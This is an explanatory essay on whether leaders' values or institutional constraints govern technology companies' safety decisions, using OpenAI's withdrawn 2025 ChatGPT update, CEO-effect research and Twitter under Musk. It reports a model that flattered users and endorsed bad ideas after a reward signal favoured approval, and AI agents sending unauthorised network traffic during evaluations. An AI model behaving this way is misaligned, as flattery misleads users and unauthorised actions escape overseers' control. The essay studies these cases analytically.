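# Leaders' values or institutions: what determines how safely technology companies behave

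## How a company decides whether a product is safe enough to release

A technology company's safety conduct is what it does to prevent harm to its users and to outsiders, not what it says or intends. Much of this conduct consists of release decisions, which are decisions to release, delay, change or withdraw a product or an AI model. To explain these decisions, some people look first to the character of the company's leaders. Others look to constraints, which here means anything that makes a company decide differently than its leaders would have chosen, such as a board that can refuse to approve a release or a court that can award damages.

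### Who holds which powers

Company law divides the work among shareholders, directors and officers. Shareholders own the company, elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they don't vote on product launches. The directors form the board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the main strategy. Officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, run the business from day to day and make nearly all release decisions or delegate them to more junior staff. One person can hold all three roles, as founders often do.

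Venture capital firms that invest in young companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and ask for board seats because the investment is risky (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The board answers to the stockholders, and these firms often hold most of the votes.

Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages other people's affairs to put those people's interests before their own. In American company law it has two main parts. Care means that directors inform themselves properly before they decide. Loyalty means that they act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and do not use their position for private gain. Directors do not owe this duty to users, so a person whom a chatbot harms has to sue under some other law. (In a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken,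 directors must also balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.)

Courts rarely hold directors liable just because a decision turned out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless the shareholders who sue can rebut that presumption, for instance by proving a conflict of interest, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects a board that approves a risky launch as well as one that gives up revenue to delay a launch. Directors also have a duty to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks, but they still have wide discretion under that duty.

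### One update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together, the two accounts let us follow the decision to release the update through most levels of the company's management.

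OpenAI's engineers first built many candidate versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. This kind of training relies on reward signals, scores that push a model towards some answers and away from others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user.

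The company gave the few candidates that scored best on intelligence and safety tests to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it. That mattered to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. His product team had made the rate of return an important measure of success.

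Then a team called Model Behavior, responsible for the chatbot's tone, tried HH by hand and found that it felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. But the team had no measurement of it, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception served mainly to track progress.

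OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the update on X as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. But it went back to a version from late March, which was one of those that Altman described on X as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept this version because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. That second decision is harder to blame on a missing test.

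A committee of the board sat above the managers. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for "major" releases, and the committee can delay a release until the leaders address its concerns. OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Neither the company nor the Times reporters said whether the committee heard of it before launch. If the update did not count as "major", the committee's power to delay releases did not cover it.

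Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety panel, confirmed that the panel can ask for delays but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

A board also depends on what managers tell it and each other. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) covers sworn testimony about an earlier OpenAI model by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip an internal safety board that reviews new models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Hers is the account of one witness in a bitter lawsuit, but if she is right, a single false statement could be enough to make a formal review step fail.

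### Where outsiders can reach the decision

Shareholders can influence a release decision only through the board, by choosing its members or pressing them. Even the board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, can fail. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Regulators can act before a release when the company needs something from them. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its new corporate structure, and in return it promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. In other cases, state officials have had to rely on requests. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, they pressed AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from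 Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists the recipients. According to Inside Investigator, the officials asked for safety tests, policies for recalling harmful models and outside audits, among other things.

In October 2026, almost eighteen months after the update, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it hurried from one model release to the next with too little safety testing. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and that it favours policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied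 to adults*).

Private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI earlier. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of their cases over psychological harm and suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen. The suits name both OpenAI and Altman, and were still undecided at the start of December 2026.

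Auditors and outside testers can examine a product before its release, but they have limited power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI companies, says that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". OpenAI, for example, brings in external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. They report what they find, and the company decides whether to release the product.

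### Two readings of the same events

On one view, conduct follows leaders' values. The law gives officers wide room, and they use it long before any launch meeting, when they choose which tests exist, which results can block a release and what the board hears. Outside penalties arrive late if they arrive at all. Anthropic sold chatbots in the same market and had a sycophancy test three years earlier, so competition alone cannot explain why OpenAI had none. (It is weaker evidence than it looks. Owning a test is different from letting it stop a launch, and the two companies differ in more than their leaders.)

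The rival view is that a company's conduct depends on the incentives its leader faces and on who can veto the leader's decisions. "This is not a story about the people," Rosenbacke and colleagues write. Each company can slow only itself, so all of them, acting in good faith, move faster than any of them thinks wise. Nobody in the April episode needed to be callous. The product team had a measure of success on which HH scored well, while the objectors had only an impression. A kinder chief executive would have had the same rivals and the same need for investors' money. Six months after that episode, with a safer model in place, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

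The effects of leaders' values and of institutions are hard to separate in practice, because leaders help design the rules that bind them, and boards and investors choose the leaders. Separating them requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't, such as a new chief executive under the same owners and laws, or a new law under the same chief executive.

### A simple model of early release

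The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A leader releases a product early if

G > wH + pL

G is the gain from early release, H is the expected harm to other people, and w is the weight the leader gives that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the company's own gain). p is the chance of a penalty, and L is its size. Let G = 100, H = 300 and, where there is a penalty, L = 300.

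| Weight on harm (w) | Chance of penalty (p) | wH | pL | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no penalty | 150 | 0 | 150 | waits |
| 0.1 | no penalty | 30 | 0 | 30 | releases |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 90 | 120 | waits |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | releases |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 90 | 90 | releases |

With no penalty, the decision depends on the leader's values: any leader with w above one third waits. A penalty can make a leader with a lower w wait, but only if it is likely enough. The leader with w = 0.1 waits once p exceeds about 0.23, while a leader with w = 0 waits only if pL > G, which here means that p must exceed one third. The third and last rows, which differ only in the leader, show that a 30% risk of a penalty stops the leader with w = 0.1 but not the one with w = 0. So values matter even in a model built from incentives, but they matter less as a penalty becomes more likely.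 The weight needed to make a leader wait falls from one third when p is zero to zero when p reaches one third, and above that every leader waits.

Competition affects the decision by raising G. If waiting would lose the market to a competitor and G therefore rises to 200, the careful leader with w = 0.5 also releases the product.

The model's largest omissions are that leaders may lack information and that other people may hold vetoes. Leaders act on their own estimate of the harm. Someone with w = 0.5 who estimates H at 150 when it is really 300 gets a total of 75 and releases, despite having decent values. OpenAI was in something like this position in April 2025, when no test in its release process measured sycophancy. The model also assumes a single decision-maker, but a person with a veto can block the release however large G is. And the penalty may fall on the company years later, after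 the leader who chose to release has left.

### What makes a veto real

Many companies formally have a committee or an officer with the power to block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this power should be taken seriously only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop it in time to help, and has something to lose by failing to do so.

To detect a problem, a company has to understand its data as well as collect it. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, during internal evaluations, but they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch has to challenge the decision before it is made. An objection recorded afterwards is only evidence that somebody objected. The power to stop must cover the decisions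 that matter, and a company can make that power ineffective by limiting it to conditions that no real release will ever meet.

The last condition is there because people don't always use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper concedes that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

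To show that a veto works, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for evidence that someone has used it, or tested it in front of independent observers. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops can mean either vigilance or poor work earlier in the process, and prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. Their case rests largely on analogies with banking, aviation and medicine, which they call "principles, not proof", and three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The conditions are still useful as tests, because a company can meet one and fail another.

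In April 2025 the Model Behavior team detected the problem and raised it, but could not stop the launch. The board's committee could delay a major release, but nothing public shows that it knew about this one. The states and the families can make OpenAI pay, but only long after the event. OpenAI responded by promising to treat faults of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good, but it did not say who would have the power to block one.

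## How much a chief executive's values change what a company does

Since 1972, management researchers have used statistics to estimate how much difference the chief executive makes to a company. They have mostly studied profits, but some have recently studied social responsibility ratings and workplace injuries, which are more closely related to how safely a company behaves.

### Why leaders might matter, and where

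Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in 1984, holds that a company comes to reflect its top managers. Executives interpret what they learn through their own experience and values, so two of them can make different choices from the same test results. Many sociologists of organisations have argued the opposite, because a new chief executive inherits factories, contracts and habits, and feels pressure to do what similar companies do. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) quotes the organisation theorist James March, who thought the top executives of major corporations were "virtually interchangeable".

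The idea of managerial discretion, the range of choices open to a chief executive, is an attempt to reconcile the two camps. An executive's values can show in what the company does only where that range is wide. Researchers scored 70 industries for discretion by asking academic experts to rate 17 of them, working out how much weight different industry features carried in those ratings, and applying the same weights to the other 53. Spending on research and advertising raises the score, while heavy capital investment lowers it. Computers scored highest, at 6.62 out of 7, and natural gas transmission scored lowest, at 2.01.

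The scores date from the late 1980s, but Hambrick and Quigley found that the ranking had changed little by 2011. AI companies would probably score high for their research spending and fast growth, but their spending on data centres would lower their score.

### Dividing up the differences between companies

Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, applied this line of research to social responsibility. They used ratings by KLD, an investment firm that records "strengths" and "concerns" for listed American companies in six areas, including products, employees and the environment. A company's score is its number of strengths minus its number of concerns. The sample covers 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies from 1993 to 2015.

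Scores differ between companies and from year to year. To divide this variation among its sources, the researchers added groups of variables to a regression one after another:

1. the calendar year, which captures national trends;
2. the average score that year of all other companies in the industry;
3. what the executive inherited, namely the company's social score, profitability and short-term financial cushion in the two years before he or she took over;
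4. a separate variable for each chief executive.

Each group's share is the extra variation that the regression explains when that group is added. Executives are added last, so their share includes only variation that the other groups don't explain. The top row of the table gives the main result, and the other rows give alternative versions of it, all in percent.

| Estimate | Year | Industry | Company | Chief executive | Unexplained |
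|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.9 | 4.1 | 33.8 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Only after a death, illness or retirement | 5.5 | 3.5 | 33.5 | 26.9 | 30.6 |
| Strengths only | 1.5 | 2.4 | 49.6 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| Concerns only | 9.3 | 13.5 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Older method: multilevel model | 4.8 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 31.1 |
| Older method: company averages | 5.6 | 7.1 | 46.0 | 12.7 | 28.6 |
| Older method: executives who changed companies | 5.4 | 13.2 | 33.7 | 6.8 | 40.9 |

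Taking the square root of a share of variation makes it easier to picture. If executives account for 29.8% of the variation in companies' scores, replacing an average executive with one who ranks above about five in six of the others moves the company's score by roughly 0.55 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). If they account for 6.8%, the same replacement moves it by 0.26, which is still not trivial.

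A second ratings database, Asset4, gave almost the same share for executives, 30.3%, though with far fewer companies.

The ratings cover much that has nothing to do with safety, such as charitable giving, and a company can collect strengths by adopting policies. The "concerns" row, which covers harmful conduct, is more relevant. There the executive's share falls to 21.2%, while industry and year together rise to almost 23%. We would expect this if the dangers of a business depend partly on its industry, since a mining company, for example, has hazards that even a kind chief executive can't remove.

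### Why the newer method finds larger effects

If a company scores 5, 10 and 12 under three successive chief executives, older methods compare each executive with the company's average over the whole period, which is 9, so the second gets credit for an improvement of 1. But the company scored 5 when she took over. Hambrick and Quigley's newer method, "CEO in context", compares her with what she inherited and credits her with an improvement of 5.

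A newer method attributes 38.5% of the variation in companies' profitability to the chief executive, compared with 16.3% and 20.4% for two older methods on the same data. One example of the difference is Lou Gerstner, who took over a loss-making IBM in 1993 and left it healthy. The newer method ranks him in the top tenth of all chief executives, while the older ones rank him in the bottom quarter because his successor did even better with the company he had rebuilt.

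The inherited position is the better benchmark for judging whether a new chief executive changed a company's course, but anything else that moves the company away from that position during the executive's tenure can be counted as the executive's doing. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, for instance, the owner, the board and the chief executive all changed within days, and this kind of calculation could not separate their effects. Two years of scores are also only a rough guide to a company's lasting habits, so some of what they miss will be attributed to the executive.

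The discretion theory predicts that the executive's share will be larger where executives have more freedom to act, and it is, though the difference is modest. Wernicke and colleagues found a share of 32.7% in high-discretion industries and 27.0% in low-discretion ones. They found a similar gap between executives who took over companies with plenty of liquid assets (32.9%) and those who took over companies with few (27.0%).

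 Even in industries that supposedly leave executives little room, more than a quarter of the variation goes with the person in charge.

### The leader's choice or the board's

Boards often replace a chief executive because they want a new strategy. If a board hires an environmentalist in order to cut pollution, and pollution falls, the board is partly responsible. Wernicke and colleagues therefore looked separately at 359 changes that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement, when a planned change of course is less likely. The executive's share in these cases was 26.9%, only slightly lower than overall, although the board still chose the successor.

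Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying chief executives who had worked for a nonprofit organisation. The share of large and mid-sized listed American companies run by such executives grew from about 8% in 2000 to nearly 35% in 2019. These companies had better social ratings and lower toxic emissions, which are a real harm rather than a rater's opinion. Boards were selecting for this background, since companies with a social responsibility committee were more likely to pick a leader who had it.

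Yet when a chief executive with nonprofit experience left suddenly because of illness, death or personal reasons, and was replaced by someone without that experience, the company's social rating fell compared with similar companies. The drop was larger when the board had few candidates to choose from. So the effect seems to come partly from the leaders themselves and partly from the people who appoint them.

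### When the chief executive goes into hospital

A cleaner test is to look at how a company performs when its chief executive is temporarily absent but keeps the job. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of Danish chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level, and investment also fell. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital.

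Poor company performance might make executives ill, or executives might put off treatment until business is slow. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and with the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The findings held, and company performance did not decline before the executives fell ill.

This is the best causal evidence that chief executives matter, but it concerns profit, and most of the companies were small or medium-sized. The effects were large in family firms and in firms with no board, where power is concentrated. When an executive is absent, the company loses their skill, energy and contacts at the same time as their values.

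For *Value-Based Leadership* (2025), Bennedsen, Chevrot-Bianco and colleagues asked 1,500 Danish chief executives how strong their personal values were and how visible these were in the company. They then looked at profits in more than 400 companies whose chief executive had gone into hospital. Profits fell if the chief executive had scored above the median, but did not measurably change otherwise. High scorers were also less likely to dismiss staff during the pandemic in the spring of 2020.

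But the score measures how strongly leaders hold their values, not whether the values are good. The researchers mention Purdue Pharma, a family company that had strongly value-driven leaders and was pivotal in the American opioid crisis. Separate measures of honesty and altruism had much smaller effects on how companies did, most of them statistically insignificant.

### Injuries at work

Injuries come closest to a direct measure of safety in this literature. Three studies compare American workplaces between 2002 and 2011, so they overlap and are not fully independent.

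One study, which its researchers summarised in Claims Journal, covers more than 500 chief executives of large companies. The researchers found out where each executive had lived between the ages of five and fifteen and whether a severe flood, hurricane or earthquake had struck the county. Companies whose leaders grew up amid the worst disasters reported about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies. The researchers think that such a childhood fosters empathy, though they did not measure empathy. The link was strongest where the executive had more power relative to the board, where unions were weak and where pressure to meet earnings targets was intense. This fits the discretion theory well, because the executive's character mattered most where other people could do least to protect the workers.

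*Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) studied chief executives who were generalists, meaning they had held more positions, in more companies and industries, than the typical chief executive. Workplaces under generalists had 0.98 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, a difference equal to 12.7% of the average of 7.7. This is evidence that leaders matter, but breadth of experience is a skill, not a value. It is also not a reliable guide to any one company. The paper gives SpaceX as a counterexample, because the company has faced scrutiny over its safety record under Elon Musk, a generalist. The evidence on what happens when one type of leader replaces the other comes from only 24 matched pairs of companies for one direction of change and 33 for the other.

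The 0.98 difference associated with the type of chief executive is about as large as the difference associated with a single legal rule. Some American states have laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue executives, and earlier research cited in the same paper found 0.95 fewer injuries per 100 workers in states without such laws. The average rate in the paper's sample changed much more, falling from 8.7 in 2002 to 3.8 in 2011 under leaders of every kind.

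*Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) reports fewer injuries under executives whose power comes from their formal position, and more under those whose power comes from owning shares. It is based on 31,924 yearly records from individual workplaces. One possible reason is that an appointed executive can lose power after a scandal, while a large owner is hard to remove. That would matter for technology companies, where founders often keep control through their shares. However, the finding is a correlation, and owner-managers may simply run more dangerous businesses.

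Selfish motives can also lead to safer workplaces. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which greedy chief executives kept safer workplaces, apparently because they feared that accidents would damage their reputation and wealth. In the earlier model, these leaders have a low w but respond to pL. An observer who saw only the injury rate might think they cared about their workers.

### How much is luck

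If companies' yearly results were pure chance, some chief executives who served three years would still have three good years and others three bad ones. That difference could wrongly appear in a statistical model as an effect of leadership.

Markus Fitza, a management researcher, showed in 2014 that much of the measured effect of chief executives on profits could be due to chance. Differences between chief executives accounted for 17.7% of the variation in real profit figures. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, they still appeared to account for 13.3%. That left 3.9% to 5.0% that he could clearly distinguish from chance.

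Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with adjusted R-squared, which includes a penalty for each added variable. The share of variation attributed to the chief executive fell to zero in the random data and was 13.0% in the real data. A multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping of executives within companies and companies within industries, put the share at 0.1% in the random data and 21.8% in the real data.

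Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. The random numbers he originally used were independent of each other, but luck in business can last. A competitor's failure or a rise in the oil price may help a company for years, possibly for most of one executive's tenure.

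Wernicke and colleagues used adjusted R-squared, so the simple version of the objection does not apply to their 29.8% figure. They add that social responsibility is a deliberate choice, which chance does not affect. This argument is more convincing for strengths than for concerns, because an oil spill or a lawsuit can be partly bad luck.

*The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied the newer method to profits in a sample seven times as large as the original. It still attributed about a third of the variation to the chief executive after adjusting for the number of variables. The share was smaller in larger companies and for executives who stayed longer.

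The lowest figure in the table, 6.8%, is not a safe minimum, because the method behind it also has problems. That method follows executives from one company to another. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) introduced it in *Managing with Style* to show that managers carry a personal style with them. But when Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, they got results generally as strong as those from the managers' real job histories. The 6.8% estimate, from the study by Wernicke and colleagues, also rests on only 48 executives.

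### What the percentages leave out

Estimates of the executive's share range from about 7% to 30% for social responsibility ratings, and the method that attributes the most to executives puts their share at 21% for harmful conduct. Nobody can convert these figures into the executive's share for safety conduct at an AI company.

One reason is that the sample leaves out several kinds of company. Wernicke and colleagues excluded highly regulated industries such as finance, where they expect chief executives to matter less, so their average is probably too high for the economy as a whole. The method also requires two years of scores under a predecessor, which excludes founders who have led their company from the start, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Founders may well have more influence than hired executives, because they also chose the early staff and wrote many of the rules. The sample contains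 no privately held companies either.

The percentages also do little to reveal constraints that apply to every company. If a law makes every car maker fit seat belts, the belts save lives, but the law explains none of the difference between one company and another. All the companies in the study were American, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be why industry and year explain so little. The small share for industry and year is therefore not evidence that laws are weak. The large share for inherited conditions also can't be attributed to institutions alone, because earlier chief executives helped create those conditions.

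Finally, a chief executive can influence a company through expertise as well as values. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos propose a theory in which managers can attend to only a few things and choose those they already understand. In a complex business, small differences in expertise then lead to large differences in what companies do, even if everyone has the same values. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in 2025 could be explained this way as easily as by indifference.

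Blettner, Chaddad and Bettis (2012) argue in *The CEO Performance Effect* that statistical analysis alone is a doubtful way to establish the size or causes of a chief executive's effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign chief executives to companies, whereas governments can randomly choose which workplaces to inspect and then compare injuries.

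## What changed at Twitter when its owner changed

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022 and became its chief executive. Within weeks, he was the only board member and few of the former senior managers remained. But the company still ran the same social network and had the same legal obligations to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. This makes the takeover a useful but rough before-and-after comparison.

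### The first weeks

Before buying Twitter, Musk promised to loosen moderation and remove spam bots, automated accounts that send junk. When the sale closed, he took the company private and became its only director. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that he fired many top executives and that most of the remaining staff left within a month through layoffs and resignations. Twitter reinstated Donald Trump's account, dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organisations that had advised it on moderation.

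Many of the people who protected users' data also left. *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which Twitter filed with the FTC under its new name, X Corp., gives the dates. Twitter had no general counsel, its top lawyer, from the day of the takeover. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and the chief privacy officer resigned a day later. An outside assessor later testified that the whole internal audit team had left too. Two weeks after the sale, Musk was the only director and had lost the four senior officers best placed to tell him that a plan was unlawful.

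At about this time Twitter was hurrying to launch a new version of Twitter Blue, its paid subscription. A privacy and security expert who had recently left the company testified that the launch went too fast for the security and privacy review that Twitter's development process required. The review was still required, but the company released the product without completing the review properly.

### Hate speech before and after

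*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study of hate speech around the takeover. It covers English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, including all of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers collected posts containing words from a list of slurs, sampling five random five-minute periods each day. They then used Perspective, Google's software for scoring toxic language, to discard posts that were probably harmless or pornographic. They read 100 random posts from before this filtering and found 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 random posts that passed the filter.

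For comparison, they also sampled ordinary posts by searching for the common words "thing", "any" and "tell". The table shows estimated weekly averages, scaled up from the sampled minutes.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
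| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Hate posts rose by about 38% relative to the number of ordinary posts. The whole hate sample is only about 3,000 posts, partly because the list catches only open slurs, not the coded language many extremists use. But the result held when the researchers changed the filter or left out reposts.

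The 2023 study had found a sharper jump among 195 accounts that had posted hate speech. The share of their posts containing hate speech quadrupled immediately after the purchase. The data ended a month later, which was too short a period to show whether the increase would last. The 2025 study found that it lasted until at least May 2023.

Musk, by contrast, posted in December 2022 that views of hate speech "continue to decline". X's stated policy was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people. If it did, views are a better measure than posts. The objection is reasonable, and the researchers could not settle it because they had no figures for views before the purchase.

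The researchers used likes instead of views, and the two correlated fairly closely in 2023 (0.61). Likes per hate post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, so there was no sign that each post was reaching fewer people. The paper is inconsistent about the rise in likes on ordinary posts, giving 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%. All three figures are well below the 70% rise in likes on hate posts. Musk did not publish the method behind his own claim, and X may define hate speech differently, since it treats "cisgender" as a slur.

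X's lawyers say the new approach to moderation ended "political censorship". They cite Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Someone who thinks Twitter's old moderators suppressed legitimate opinions could accept every number in the table and still prefer the new policy.

Musk had also vowed to "defeat the spam bots or die trying", and few people dispute that spam is bad. Yet Hickey and colleagues found no significant change in how much coordinated accounts posted, and the average account looked slightly more like a bot than before. The 2023 study suggests that Twitter had lost too many of the people who removed bots. An owner can loosen moderation just by telling staff to do less of it, but fighting spam takes skilled people.

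### Why the comparison is not clean

Hate speech began to rise just before Musk bought Twitter, when he could not yet have changed its policies. Hickey and colleagues think some users may have begun posting it early because they expected looser moderation. If so, Musk's declared values still contributed to the rise, but through users' expectations rather than any decision at Twitter.

Outside events also contributed to the increase. The United States held midterm elections in November 2022, and the largest spike in hate speech came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman. Without that peak week, the increase in hate posts is 44%. The study also didn't compare Twitter with another social network, so it can't show how much hate speech would have risen anyway. For these reasons, the researchers do not claim that Musk's decisions caused the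 increase.

A harder problem is that more changed than the leader's values. The cuts to the moderation teams may have mattered, but an owner with conventional views about speech might have made them too, to save money. Musk also gained powers that a hired chief executive does not have. Under the old structure, a chief executive with the same opinions would have answered to a board that could dismiss him.

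X has also become harder for outsiders to check. During the 2025 study, the company changed its data access rules and cut the researchers off, which left them with smaller samples for the later months.

### The order that stayed in force

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts stated duties for a number of years, usually without admitting that it broke the law. If the company breaches a duty, the FTC can seek penalties for the breach itself. Without an order, the agency would have to investigate and build a new case.

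Twitter's first order dates from 2011, after hackers had broken in and sent false tweets from accounts including Barack Obama's. The company paid no fine but promised not to mislead users about privacy and security. From 2013 to 2019 it broke that promise, according to the FTC, by using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security to target advertisements. More than 140 million users had supplied them. Twitter disclosed the practice itself in 2019. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a stricter order that runs until 2042. Under the new order, the company must:

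- run a privacy and security programme that controls who can reach users' data;
- have an outside assessor, whom the FTC approves, examine the programme every two years;
- leave decisions about users' data to a small group of designated officers;
- answer written questions from FTC staff within fourteen days, under penalty of perjury.

The order also binds the company's "successors and assigns", so the sale to Musk did not end it. It does not cover which posts the company removes. Musk was therefore free to change the rules on hate speech but not those on access to private data, which allows a rough comparison within one company.

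The earlier violations also show that an order can fail under other leaders. Before Musk bought Twitter, the company misused the security data for more than six years while the 2011 order was in force.

### "Full access to everything"

In early December 2022, Musk invited several writers to examine Twitter's internal messages about past moderation decisions, a project known as the Twitter Files. One of them wrote publicly that her team had "extensive, unfiltered access" to internal communications and systems. Those systems also held private messages and other personal data.

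The fullest account of what happened next is a February letter from Lina Khan, the chair of the FTC, to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee (FTC, 2024). Musk had reportedly told staff to give one outside writer "full access to everything at Twitter". Twitter assigned the writer a company laptop and an internal account, and planned to add "elevated privileges" beyond those of an average employee.

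Long-serving information security employees then stepped in because they feared the arrangement would expose private data and breach the order. The writers got no direct access to the systems and instead worked with employees who looked things up for them.

Khan concluded that Musk had directed employees to do something that would have violated the order, and that the order had worked. She had an interest in that conclusion, because Jordan had been questioning her agency's treatment of Twitter. But her account draws on sworn testimony by former employees, and she acknowledges facts that don't help her case, such as that the writers had more limited access than their posts had suggested.

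The FTC order specifically required Twitter to control access to users' data, so the security staff could object on legal grounds and not just out of caution. A $150 million penalty only months earlier made the legal risk credible. The order also gave FTC staff the power to demand answers and take testimony afterwards, which is how the intervention became public. But the agency did not stop anything at the time, and its staff learned of the access from media reports and the writers' own posts.

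The employees did the rest. They understood the order, saw that the instruction conflicted with it and found a way for the writers to work without handling the data themselves. If they had simply obeyed, the FTC could only have investigated and perhaps sought a penalty after the exposure. If there had been no order, they might still have objected, but they would have been asking an owner who had just dismissed much of the workforce to trust their judgement. (The OpenAI team that disliked the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 had no comparable legal duty to point to.)

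The Twitter Blue launch shows how much depended on those employees. The same order was in force, but according to the testimony, the company did not carry out the proper review. The difference may be that the writers needed someone in security to give them access to the systems, while a product team could launch without waiting for the reviewers. The FTC did not call the launch a breach of the order in its letter, and X maintains that it has never breached the order.

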